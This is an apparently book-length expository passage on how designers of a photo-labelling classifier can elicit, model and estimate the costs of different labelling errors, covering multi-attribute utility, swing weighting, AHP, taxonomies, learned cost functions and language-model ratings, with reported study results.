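With all the methods so far, respondents judge particular errors, so the number of questions grows with the number of error types. A designer can ask about kinds of harm instead. Calling a person a gorilla is bad because it insults someone, and calling medicine "sweets" is bad because a child might eat it. If a respondent can say how bad insults and injuries are, the designer can calculate how bad any error is from how much of each harm it causes. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in the 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It is called multi-attribute utility, where an attribute is a scale for one kind of consequence.

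The photo service might use six attributes: physical injury, insult, financial loss, loss of privacy, wasted time, and reversibility (how hard the harm is to undo). *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, gives the usual range as six to twenty attributes. If each attribute has five levels, with insult running from "nobody would mind" to "a racist insult", the levels combine in 15,625 ways (5⁶), far too many to ask about. Under the simplest assumptions, 23 answers are enough.

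### Adding harms and multiplying them

The simplest model adds the harms up:

**cost = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + w₆·v₆**

Here v is the score of the error's level on an attribute, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst level. The weight w is the cost of that attribute's worst level on its own, and the six weights add up to 1. A respondent can score the three levels in between with the standard gamble described earlier, with the worst level and no harm as the lottery's outcomes. This takes 18 scores across the six attributes. Five trade-offs between attributes then determine the weights.

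Adding is legitimate only under a strict condition, which Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, state in terms of lotteries. The respondent must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each attribute, taken by itself, has the same chances in both. A designer could test this with the following question:

*Fault A gives a user an even chance of being severely insulted and also losing $100, or of coming to no harm. Fault B gives the user an even chance of being insulted or of losing $100, but never both. Is one fault worse?*

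Both faults carry a 50 percent chance of the insult and a 50 percent chance of the loss, so the additive model fits only a respondent who thinks neither fault is worse. Someone who thinks A is worse believes the harms compound when they occur together, while someone who thinks B is worse believes they overlap.

The multiplicative model allows for either:

**1 + k·cost = (1 + k·w₁·v₁) × (1 + k·w₂·v₂) × … × (1 + k·w₆·v₆)**

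The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so the respondent must supply six instead of five. The constant k follows from the weights, because an error at the worst level of every attribute must still have a cost of 1. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) shows that k is positive if the weights add up to less than 1, which means that harms compound, and negative if they add up to more. For example, if there were only two attributes, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4, k would be 2.5, and an error at the worst level of both would have a cost of 1 instead of 0.7.

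Keeney gives two conditions for three or more attributes, which together guarantee that one of the two models fits. Both concern a single attribute that the designer picks, such as financial loss:

- **Preferential independence:** the trade-off between financial loss and any other attribute doesn't depend on the rest. *Would you accept losing $50 to turn a severe insult into a mild one? Would you still accept if the error had also injured you?*
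- **Utility independence:** choices between gambles on financial loss don't depend on the other attributes. *Would you rather lose $100 for certain or take an even chance of losing $250 or nothing? Would your answer change if the error had also insulted you?*

People without technical training can answer such questions. Keeney asked similar questions of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two attributes were shortages of blood and blood that passed its legal age limit. The nurse, who had a liberal arts degree, gave answers that satisfied utility independence.

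The value people place on reversibility would depend on how much harm there is to undo. Nobody would give up anything to make a harmless error easier to undo, but they might give up a lot if the error had cost them $1,000. Neither model can represent this, because both count "impossible to undo" as harmful even when there is nothing to undo. The multiplicative model also has only one k, so it can't let insult and injury compound while insult and financial loss overlap.

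### Letting chosen attributes interact

Generalized additive independence, which Peter Fishburn introduced, relaxes the condition for attributes that the designer chooses. The model adds up costs for groups of attributes, and one attribute can belong to several groups. For the photo service, reversibility could go with insult, since an insulting label that stays up for a year does more damage than one that disappears within a minute, and also with financial loss, since the service can refund some losses. The levels of injury can already say how lasting the injury is, and nobody can give back lost privacy or time. That leaves five groups:

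**cost = f₁(injury) + f₂(insult, reversibility) + f₃(loss, reversibility) + f₄(privacy) + f₅(time)**

Insult and injury are in separate groups, so the respondent must still be indifferent between faults A and B when they involve those two. But insult and reversibility can now combine in any way.

When groups share an attribute, one group's values mean nothing by themselves, so an elicitation question such as "how bad is the insult part?" has no definite answer. In a small example from Braziunas and Boutilier, two combinations of levels have the values 10 and 5 in one group. Subtracting 5 from the first and adding 5 to the second reverses their order, but opposite adjustments to the other group's values keep every total the same.

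Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing any attribute outside the group that is linked to it through a shared attribute. To score the combinations of insult and reversibility, the designer tells the respondent that there is no financial loss. The questions needn't mention injury, privacy or time, since those can't affect the answers. Only the questions that put the groups on a common scale involve complete outcomes. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), there are two of these questions per group, as in the additive model. For the photo service, half of them are unnecessary because the lowest outcome for every group is the same harmless one.

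Insult and reversibility have 25 combinations, but the five with no insult all have a cost of zero, which leaves 20 costs to elicit. Financial loss and reversibility add another 20, and the three remaining attributes add four each. The total is 52, or 51 after choosing a unit. This is more than twice the 23 answers the additive model needs, but a respondent could still finish in an afternoon.

### Swing weighting

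The usual way to set the weights is swing weighting, in which respondents judge the improvement from an attribute's worst level to its best. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guide, explains why it is a mistake to ask only about importance. Safety is important to a family buying a car, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice. Likewise, people will say that injuries matter more than insults, but a service whose wrong labels could cause no injury worse than a stomach ache should give injury a low weight.

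For the photo service, the procedure could go like this:

1. Describe the worst level in each group, such as a child in hospital after eating pills labelled "sweets", or a racist label that nobody can take down.
2. Ask the respondent to imagine an error that is at its worst in every group, and to choose the one group they would most want to move to "no harm". That swing gets 100 points.
3. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth by comparison. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
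4. Multiply each error's scores by the points and add up the results.

Suppose a respondent gives 100 points to injury, 50 to insult, 20 to privacy, 10 to financial loss and 1 to wasted time. If labelling a person "statue" wastes time at a level that scores 0.5, the cost of that error is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Labelling a person "gorilla" wastes the same time and is also the worst insult, so its cost is 0.5 + 50 = 50.5. The ratio is 101, close to the ratio of the invented costs used earlier, 100 and 1. But a respondent who thinks in multiples of five might give wasted time 5 points instead of 1, which would make the ratio 21.

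A designer should therefore check which decisions would change under different weights. In the British guidance's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 percent, and lowering two others to compensate, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. Weights can easily be wrong by that much, partly because people tend to adjust them too little for an attribute's range and to give a harm more weight when the designer splits it into two attributes.

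### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, respondents compare attributes two at a time and say how many times more important one is, on a scale from 1 to 9. They compare the levels of each attribute in the same way. Six attributes with five levels each require 75 comparisons, 15 between attributes and 60 between levels. The analyst puts the ratios in a table and uses the table's principal eigenvector to find the weights that best fit them.

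Most of these comparisons are redundant, since five would be enough to link six attributes, but the extra ones show how consistent the respondent is. Someone who rates injury 3 times as important as insult, and insult 3 times as important as financial loss, should rate injury 9 times as important as financial loss. If n is the number of items and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, λ equals n for perfectly consistent answers and is larger otherwise. This gives two measures:

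**consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)**

**consistency ratio = consistency index / average index for random answers**

If the respondent answers 5 instead of 9 in the last comparison, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, λ is 3.04, and the consistency ratio is 3 to 4 percent, depending on which published figure for random answers the analyst uses. *Inconsistency Ratio and Prediction* (Mulye, 1996) gives the usual rule of thumb that a ratio of 10 percent or less is good, less than 20 percent is acceptable, and anything higher means the respondent should revise some answers.

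The measure fails when costs differ as much as they do for the photo service. Suppose a respondent believes that three harms are in the ratio 81 to 9 to 1. Comparing each harm with the next mildest gives 9 both times, but comparing the worst with the mildest should give 81, and the scale stops at 9. The consistency ratio is then about 50 percent, which is very poor, even though the respondent's views are consistent. The worst harm's calculated weight is only 19 times that of the mildest.

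A low ratio doesn't show that the answers are right, either. Mulye gives the example of someone who judges the heights of three buildings, which are 100, 200 and 400 metres tall, to be in the proportions 1 to 2 to 6. The judgements are perfectly consistent, but the last figure should be 4. Mulye also tested the ratio on 120 students who rated running shoes. Students with more consistent answers gave slightly more predictable ratings of other shoes, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.27 between inconsistency and predictive accuracy. The link might have been stronger if the students had been unable to revise their comparisons to lower the ratio.

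A more serious objection is rank reversal. *Multi-criteria analysis* notes that adding an option can reverse the order of two unrelated options. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) notes that even adding a copy of an existing option can do this. Reversals occur because the original AHP divides each score by the total for all the options. Suppose error A scores 6 for insult and 2 for financial loss, error B scores 2 and 5, and the two attributes have equal weight. The table shows what happens when the designer adds error C, which is exactly as harmful as A.

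| Scores divided by | Errors on the list | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the total | A, B | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| the total | A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| the highest score | A, B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| the highest score | A, B, C | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that dividing by the highest score, which they call the ideal mode, preserves the order. If an option added later scores higher, its score can exceed 1 and the others stay the same. They also argue that some reversals are reasonable. In an example they borrow, a woman slightly prefers hat *a* to hat *b*, but chooses *b* when she learns the shop has a second copy of *a*, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

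That defence works for hats, whose value can depend on being unique, but not for errors. Calling a person a gorilla is just as insulting after the service adds "chimpanzee" to its list of labels, so a designer who uses the AHP for error costs should use the ideal mode.

### How well the weights predict choices

Several studies have checked elicited weights against choices that were not used to estimate them. Meißner and Decker did this in *An Empirical Comparison of CBC and AHP for Measuring Consumer Preferences*, with 119 people choosing between coffee machines with six attributes. About half answered 37 comparisons for the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). The rest did a choice-based conjoint analysis (CBC), in which people choose between complete products and the analyst infers the weights. Everyone then made two further choices between three machines.

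The AHP weights predicted 68.0 percent of these choices and the conjoint weights 69.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing would get 33 percent, but that is a weak baseline, since price was one of the most important attributes and picking the cheapest machine might have predicted many of the choices. When Meißner and Decker repeated one of the choices, only about 77 percent of people gave the same answer, so they estimate that no method could have predicted more than about 87 percent. The AHP weights did better at predicting each machine's share of all choices, with an average error of 1.6 percentage points, against 6.3 for the conjoint weights.

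The method that predicts better seems to vary with the problem. *An Empirical-Comparison of 3 Variants of the AHP and 2 Variants* (1998) found no significant difference on one problem and an advantage for the AHP on a more complex one. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, a large national study, found that models combining several kinds of question consistently predicted better than models using only one.

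Safety judgements have been tested less. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem used a more general version of the multiplicative model, which needed eight scaling constants, and compared its predictions with each pilot's choices between 40 pairs of situations. They called the results satisfactory, but Keeney's survey gives no figure.

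Swing weights may be too similar for the photo service. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues asked 459 Dutch people with diabetes about seven features of glucose monitors, using both swing weighting and choices between complete devices. Cost received the most weight with both methods. But the largest swing weight was only 1.4 times the smallest, compared with 14.9 times for the weights inferred from choices. Respondents could give each swing any number of points up to 100, and over 55 percent gave the same number to at least two swings.

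Whichello and colleagues suspect that swing weighting itself produces nearly equal weights, because weights calculated from the rankings alone differed only 1.5-fold. But their formula for those weights gives each person's first-ranked feature about 18 times the weight of the seventh, so the average weights can be this close only if people ranked the features very differently. The weights may instead be nearly equal because individual respondents had strong preferences that cancelled out in the average.

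*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the same two methods with 307 lung cancer patients. Both methods ranked survival first, and choices again produced more uneven weights. Each patient's two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.53 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither study tested the weights on held-back choices, so it isn't clear which method came closer to what patients wanted. *Does technique matter*, a pilot study of six weighting techniques, also found nearly identical group averages across techniques, at about 46 percent of the maximum value, but individual figures from pairwise comparisons ranged from 38 to 59 percent.

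### Placing the errors on the attributes

Even with perfect weights, an error's cost can be calculated only after someone has scored its level on each attribute. If the levels depend on the pair of labels, covering 999,000 error types on six attributes takes 5,994,000 scores. At ten seconds each, that is 16,650 hours, six times as long as asking for the cost of every error directly.

The extra work has an advantage, because the scores and the weights can come from different people. Paid staff can supply the scores, since whether a label might get someone hurt is mostly a factual question, and a model may be able to predict many of the missing ones. Once the scores exist, each new respondent can produce a complete cost matrix with only 23 answers, or 51 with the interactions. With direct ratings, each person would have to start from scratch.

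A much faster version scores each label separately, once as the label given and once as the true label, which takes only 12,000 scores, or about 33 hours. It can work well for physical injury. Someone who sees the label "sweets" may eat what is in the picture, and medicine is dangerous to eat, so multiplying the two scores gives a high risk for medicine labelled "sweets". For sweets labelled "medicine", both scores are low, so the risk is low. The two errors rightly get different risks, although nobody has looked at either pair.

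Insult is harder. Suppose the true levels, from 0 to 4, are as follows:

| Label given | Truth: person | Truth: dog |
|---|---|---|
| gorilla | 4 | 0 |
| statue | 0 | 0 |

If the service calculates each entry by adding a score for the assigned label and a score for the true label, the gap between "gorilla" and "statue" must be the same in both columns. Here it is 4 in one and 0 in the other. The least-squares fit gives 3 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row, so every entry is off by one level.

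The effect on decisions is worse than these numbers suggest. Suppose every cost is a sum A(i) + B(j), where A(i) depends on the label given and B(j) on the true label, and correct labels cost nothing. Write p(i) for the probability that label i is correct. The expected cost of label i is then:

**A(i)·(1 − p(i)) − B(i)·p(i) + S**

S is the sum of p(j)·B(j) over all the labels, so it doesn't change with the label the service chooses. The choice between "gorilla" and "dog" therefore depends only on the probabilities of those two labels. If the network gives a photo a 5 percent chance of showing something else, whether that is a person or a horse doesn't affect the choice. A high B for "person" can lead the service to leave the photo unlabelled, but it counts against "statue" as much as against "gorilla".

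Multiplying the label's score by the subject's score gives all four entries in the table if "gorilla" scores 4 as an insult, "statue" scores 0, a person scores 1, and a dog scores 0. But it is hard to get someone to give "gorilla" a 4. The word is harmless as the name of an animal, so a person who scores the label by itself will probably give it 0. Only someone who imagines the label on a photo of a person, and knows how racists have used the word, will score it higher, and that person has already judged the label and subject together.

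Even well-informed scores can't represent insults aimed at particular groups. The list might also include "police officer", for whom "pig" is a familiar insult, and "grandmother", for whom "witch" is. If multiplied scores make "pig" twice as insulting as "witch" to a police officer, they must also make it twice as insulting as "witch" to a grandmother.

A reasonable compromise is to score labels separately for most purposes, but to score insult for each pair of correct and wrong labels when the photo shows a person. This adds only 999 scores to the 12,000, which takes less than three hours, and somebody would have to decide how bad it is to label a person "gorilla".

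## Estimating the costs nobody was asked about

Even a patient panel of respondents won't be asked about most of the photo service's 999,000 error costs, but the decision rule needs a number for each one. The designer has to fill the gaps by assuming that the missing costs follow some pattern. For example, errors between related labels might be mild, or all the errors in a group might cost about the same. Most bad guesses about these costs will do little harm, because the network hardly ever makes errors like confusing a turtle with a jet ski, but a bad guess about the cost of mislabeling photos of people can do a lot.

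### Distance in a tree of labels

A taxonomy arranges labels in a tree, with specific labels at the bottom and broader categories above them. A designer can set the cost of an error to the height of the lowest category that contains both the label the system gave and the true label (their lowest common ancestor). Confusing two breeds of terrier then has a low cost because both are terriers, while confusing a terrier with a jet ski has a high cost because only a very broad category contains both.

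Estimating these costs takes no questions if someone has already built the taxonomy. ImageNet, a large photo collection for training and testing classifiers, took its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by what is a kind of what. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) recounts that researchers began scoring classifiers by tree height soon after ImageNet appeared. The organisers of ImageNet's annual competition then dropped the measure because it ranked the entrants in the same order as a plain count of errors. Bertinetto and colleagues wanted to revive it, and found that classifiers made far fewer mistakes than in earlier years but that the average severity of the remaining ones had barely changed.

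Suppose the photo service uses a small biological taxonomy:

| Category | Height | Labels in it |
|---|---|---|
| primate | 1 | person, gorilla |
| animal | 2 | person, gorilla, dog |
| object | 3 | person, gorilla, dog, statue |

Under the tree, calling a person a gorilla costs 1, because "primate" contains both labels, and calling a person a statue costs 3. The invented costs used so far were 100 for "gorilla" and 1 for "statue", so the tree puts the two errors in the wrong order. For the blurred photo from the first section (80 percent gorilla, 15 percent dog, 5 percent person), the tree gives expected costs of 0.35 for "gorilla", 1.10 for "person" and 1.70 for "dog". The service therefore prints "gorilla", with a regret of 3.25, as it would if every error cost the same.

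Using WordNet would not help much. It places "person" directly under "organism" instead of among the primates, so every animal label on a photo of a person has the same cost, and "statue" still has a higher one. WordNet also gives the wrong order for the example that Bertinetto and colleagues use to motivate their work, in which a self-driving car does less harm by mistaking a lamppost for a tree than by mistaking a person for a tree. People and trees are both organisms in WordNet and lampposts are not, so costs based on height in the hierarchy make the lamppost mistake worse.

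Tree height also can't express asymmetry, because two labels have the same lowest common ancestor whichever of them is the true one. A designer could fix this by asking for two costs at every branching point, one for each direction. A tree with 1,000 labels has at most 999 branching points, so this would take up to 1,998 answers, or about five and a half hours at ten seconds each. Calling a person a gorilla could then have a higher cost than the reverse. However, each answer would apply to every error that crosses the branching point in that direction. If "person" splits off from all other organisms at once, labeling a photo of a person "hibiscus" would have the same cost as labeling it "gorilla".

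Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks to avoid distant mistakes, using 608 ImageNet labels arranged in a tree of height 13. An ordinary network was wrong on 31.6 percent of images, and its mistakes had an average height of 6.97. One of the new training methods reduced the average height to 6.58 but raised the error rate to 37.2 percent. The average cost per image, which is the error rate times the average height, therefore rose from 2.20 to 2.45. The average mistake was milder only because the network made many more mild mistakes. On a collection of 1,010 species, one of the gentler settings lowered the average height from 2.43 to 2.33 without adding errors.

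When they shuffled the tree at random, the networks became much worse at keeping their mistakes close to the correct label. A network seems to learn cost patterns more easily when they follow visual resemblance. That is a problem for the gorilla error, which is costly even though the network treats the two labels as similar. In an older, more encouraging experiment, *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way*, Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) gave each ordered pair of labels its own training penalty. They randomly picked between 10 and 50 of the 90 possible errors among ten labels and penalised only those. With a moderate penalty, the networks made far fewer of the chosen errors and their overall accuracy hardly changed. So asymmetric training costs don't have to follow a taxonomy, at least with ten labels, but somebody still has to supply them.

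### Groups of labels that share a cost

Another shortcut is to divide the labels into groups and give one cost to all the errors between any two groups. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, use two groups, "sensitive" and "insensitive". In medicine, the sensitive labels could be the malignant tumours and the insensitive ones the benign tumours. The whole matrix then needs only four numbers, however many labels there are. They tried this on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, with 100 sensitive labels and these costs:

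| Label given | Truth: insensitive | Truth: sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| insensitive | 1 | 200 |
| sensitive | 5 | 2 |

Correct labels have zero cost. If the network divides its probability between one label from each group, minimising expected cost means choosing the sensitive label once its probability exceeds 5/205, or 2.4 percent. On ordinary test images, the average cost fell from 6.47 to 2.38 when the classifier minimised expected cost instead of picking the most probable label. Accuracy also fell, from 68.3 to 61.2 percent, or 71 more wrong labels per 1,000 images.

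Hartnett and colleagues chose the four numbers themselves instead of eliciting them from people. They call the numbers mostly arbitrary and picked them so that the costs would visibly affect the results without making the classifier always choose the safest prediction. They also assigned labels to the groups at random. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can use a block matrix with 1,000 labels, but it doesn't show that dividing labels into two groups can capture what people care about.

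For the photo service they can't. A designer might mark both "person" and "gorilla" as sensitive, since both call for care. Labeling a person a gorilla would then be an error within the sensitive group, with a cost of 2. If only "person" is sensitive, that error costs 200, but so does labeling a person a statue. If only "gorilla" is sensitive, wrongly labeling a photo "gorilla" costs 5 whether it shows a person or a dog.

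Using more groups solves this particular problem. Suppose the designer uses four: "person" alone, labels that insult people, other animals, and everything else. Four groups make 16 blocks, but "person" can't be confused with itself, so the designer needs only 15 costs. For a picture of a person, an insulting label can now have a cost of 100, another animal label 40, and "statue" 1. Twenty groups would need up to 400 costs. A respondent could supply these in 67 minutes at ten seconds each, after someone had spent about three hours sorting the 1,000 labels into groups.

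I think this is the best value of any shortcut so far.

Its weak point is sorting the labels into groups. If nobody recognises a label as an insult, it goes into the wrong group and gets an ordinary cost, and nobody can detect the mistake from the matrix.

### Human judgements of similarity

A designer can also ask people which confusions seem reasonable, instead of relying on a taxonomy. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) did this in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels, such as "dog", "ship" and "truck". They paid 50 online workers $2 each for about ten minutes' work. For each label, a worker saw 36 sample images and rated from 0 to 4 how reasonable it would be to mistake them for each of the other nine labels. Each worker gave 90 ratings, one for each error type, so the answers can be asymmetric.

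Olmo and colleagues then trained a network to prefer mistakes that people found reasonable. Its accuracy was 91.2 percent, compared with 91.9 percent for an ordinary network. Using WordNet similarities instead of the workers' ratings reduced accuracy to 86.0 percent. On both of the researchers' scores for reasonable mistakes, the ordinary network scored highest on the standard test images, but the network trained on the workers' ratings scored higher than the ordinary network on less familiar images.

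The researchers did not ask people about larger sets of labels. They considered ratings too expensive for CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, so they took similarities from WordNet, and they recommend existing databases like it for ImageNet too. At the rate they paid, 50 ratings of each of the photo service's 999,000 error types would cost about $1.1 million. With the WordNet similarities, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 70.5 percent. Of the images that both the old and the new network got wrong, the two networks gave the same wrong label to 69 percent. The new network's label was closer to the truth for 18 percent and further away for 13 percent, as measured by WordNet itself.

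A bigger problem is that a reasonable mistake may still be harmful. In 2013, Google's photo team excused errors that a person might make. Olmo and colleagues give the example of a car that sees a kangaroo. Calling it a boy is a stranger mistake than calling it some other animal, but the car will still stop. They also discuss the gorilla label and suggest recruiting raters who know about such insults, or telling raters which errors reinforce prejudice. Their similarity ratings supply only the weights for how surprising an error is, and they would combine these with two other sets of weights, for the error's effects on the task and on society.

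### A function that predicts the cost

All these shortcuts fix the pattern in advance. A designer can also train a program to find one. The program, typically a neural network, receives the label given, the true label and any useful context, such as the photo, and returns a predicted cost. Write f(i, j, x) for its prediction when the service gives label i to photo x and the truth is j. Training adjusts the network, a little at a time, to reduce its average loss on the answers people have given. For ratings, the usual loss is the squared difference:

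**loss = (f(i, j, x) − rating)²**

For comparisons, in which a respondent has called error A worse than error B, it is:

**loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(f(B) − f(A))))**

The fraction is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the respondent's answer, with e^f as an error's strength. The loss is therefore small when the function scores A much higher than B.

The function can fill in missing costs because it uses descriptions of the labels, not just their names. Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. If respondents have rated "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" as terrible labels for a person, the function will probably predict that "baboon" is terrible too. Unlike a single matrix entry, the prediction can also depend on who is in the photo.

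Developers of language models use the same method for outputs that have no fixed list of labels. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, including ones nobody has rated. Because each comparison involves a single prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, just as adding a constant to a column of a cost matrix doesn't change any decision. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common baseline unless the developers also ask people other kinds of questions.

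In radiology, the cost of an error can depend on context, such as the patient's age. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares a computer-written chest X-ray report with a reference report. A language model, GPT-5.2, finds the discrepancies and grades each finding by rules written with heart and lung radiologists. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, a less urgent one that still affects treatment 0.5, a minor one 0.25, and an expected one 0. Calcium deposits in the aorta get 0 in a 75-year-old, for whom they are normal, but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old. A cost matrix with a single entry for missing these deposits would give both patients the same cost.

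Baharoon and colleagues compared the results with the number of significant errors that six radiologists had found in 50 cases. The rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.74 for a plain count of the program's errors and 0.77 to 0.80 for the weighted count. The weights help to separate significant errors from trivial ones. But the radiologists' figure was also a count, so the comparison can't show whether an urgent finding should weigh four times or four hundred times as much as a minor one.

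### Why rare, extreme costs are the hardest to learn

A function trained on a sample of answers will tend to be least accurate on the costs that matter most, mainly because the sample contains few of them. Suppose 50 of the service's 999,000 error types are severe insults and the designer collects ratings for 10,000 types chosen at random. The sample has a 60 percent chance of missing all 50. If it does, the function has to predict their costs from errors that look similar, such as calling a person a dog or a monkey a gorilla, and most of those are much milder.

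Collecting more answers about insults helps, but the choice of loss can still lead the model to underestimate their cost. With squared differences, a few costs in the hundreds would dominate training, so designers often fit the logarithm of the cost instead. On that scale, predicting 30 for a cost of 100 is no worse than predicting 0.3 for a cost of 1. But the consequences can be very different. Lowering the cost of the gorilla error from 100 to 30 was enough to make the service print the insult on the blurred photo.

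Training on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. When everyone agrees that an insult is worse than a harmless error, their answers still don't show how much worse it is. Rating scales have the same problem, because raters can't go above the top mark.

The usual measures of accuracy will not reveal the problem. If a function put the 50 worst insults in the middle of the list but ranked every other error type perfectly, its rank correlation with the true costs would still be above 0.999. A designer should test the function separately on errors known to be severe, and keep those errors out of the training data.

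### Costs from annotators' disagreement

Some researchers derive a separate cost for each example from the votes of the people who labelled it. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) argue that a mistake on a clear case is worse than a mistake on a borderline one. If ten people all call a comment toxic, a classifier that disagrees has plainly failed, but if they split six to four, either answer is defensible. Their formula for yes-or-no labels is:

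**cost = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|**

A mistake on the unanimous comment has a cost of 2.40, and a mistake on the divided one has a cost of 0.34. A classifier's weighted error rate is the total cost of its mistakes divided by the total cost of all the examples. On 1.8 million online comments, one classifier had an ordinary error rate of 5.3 percent but a weighted rate of 1.8 percent, so most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about. For photos of injured turkeys, the two rates were 6.7 and 4.2 percent. Kang and Mussmann also tried several ways of using the costs in training, such as giving costly examples more weight or showing them more often, but the benefits were inconsistent.

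These costs measure how clear a case is, not how much harm a mistake does. If ten people agree that a photo shows a person, "gorilla" and "statue" get the same cost. If the photo is so dark that they split five to five on whether it shows a person, the formula gives a cost of zero, and the service could label it "gorilla" without penalty, even though the label could still hurt the person in the photo.

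The votes should probably be used to estimate the probabilities in the decision rule, not the costs. Suppose every error has a cost of 1 and a comment has a 60 percent chance of being toxic. The expected cost is 0.6 for calling it harmless and 0.4 for calling it toxic, a difference of only 0.2. For a comment that is certainly toxic, the difference is 1. The rule therefore already treats mistakes on borderline comments as less serious, even when nobody has specified any costs. The formula also depends on how many people vote. It gives a unanimous verdict a value of 2.40 with ten voters and 4.62 with a hundred, although the mistake is no more harmful.

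### Costs proposed by language models

A language model can rate every error type. If each rating took 200 tokens (pieces of words) at $1 per million tokens, one pass through the photo service's 999,000 types would cost about $200, against $42,000 for the human raters in the first section. People could then check the model's ratings instead of rating every type from scratch.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, used language models to set the cost of failing each question in a 15,000-question test. From four questions at a time, the models picked the one where a failure would have the worst consequences and the one where it would have the mildest. These two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs, so this is more efficient than comparing pairs one by one. Lei and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the picks, converted each score into a cost, and collected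 human annotations for some questions as a check.

How the ranking is converted into costs matters as much as the ranking itself. In their scheme, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and declining a question that has an answer loses 2. A system should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). The same ranking is compatible with an L of 10 or 50 for the worst question, but the system would need a 73 percent chance of being right in the first case and 94 percent in the second.

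Another way to save work is to let an item inherit its cost from a similar one. *MME-Safety* (2026) describes a safety test that pairs images with text. GPT-4o scored the harm of only two basic versions of each request, from 0 to 10. Disguised versions of the same request received the same score, on the assumption that disguise doesn't change the harm. The photo service could let "ape" inherit its costs from "gorilla", but "statue" shouldn't inherit them just because it is also a wrong label for a person.

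How closely such ratings match human ones depends on the kind of harm. The test closest to the photo service is *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, in which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 students and four language models score picture descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, in a person's gender or age or in the colour or type of their clothes. The students scored gender errors 26 points lower than age errors, and colour errors 16 points lower. GPT-4o scored gender errors only 9 points lower than age errors, and colour errors 2 points higher. Only Doubao ranked the four errors in the same order as the students, and its scores differed less between errors than theirs did.

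A high correlation can hide such differences. DeepSeek-V3 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the students' scores for text-only items, even though it also treated colour errors as slightly milder than age errors. The scores also measured the quality of the description, so a low score didn't necessarily mean the error would hurt anyone.

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected 1,580 associations, such as one between being Jewish and working in finance, from stories written by 23 language models. They asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one on a five-point scale, and every model answered the same question three times. The rank correlation between people's ratings and the models' was 0.62. The models underrated harm involving age, religion, immigration status, education and income,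 and overrated harm involving gender. Because models from different companies shared these biases, averaging several models would not remove them.

Models also tend to be too strict. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed nine language models on a scale based on human judgements of hateful comments, and all nine found signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in radiology, using 400 pairs of reports. Half the pairs differed by an error that clinicians considered significant, and half by a harmless change. The table shows how often some of the eight models tested judged each half correctly. The models either found and graded the differences in one step or graded them in a separate second step.

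| Model | Significant errors, one step | Harmless changes, one step | Significant errors, two steps | Harmless changes, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |

Newer models may do better, but the extra step gives reason for caution because it made GPT-5.1 more lenient and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much stricter on the same reports. A designer who asks a model for costs in only one way won't know how much the answers depend on the wording.

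Lu and colleagues also trained the small Qwen3-8B model on 4,000 artificial report pairs, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written and clinicians had checked for quality. After training, the model recognised 70.5 percent of harmless changes, up from 8 percent. But it caught only 78.5 percent of significant errors, down from 96.5 percent, so it missed 43 of the 200 instead of 7. Average accuracy rose from about 52 to 74.5 percent, which looks like a large improvement unless a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

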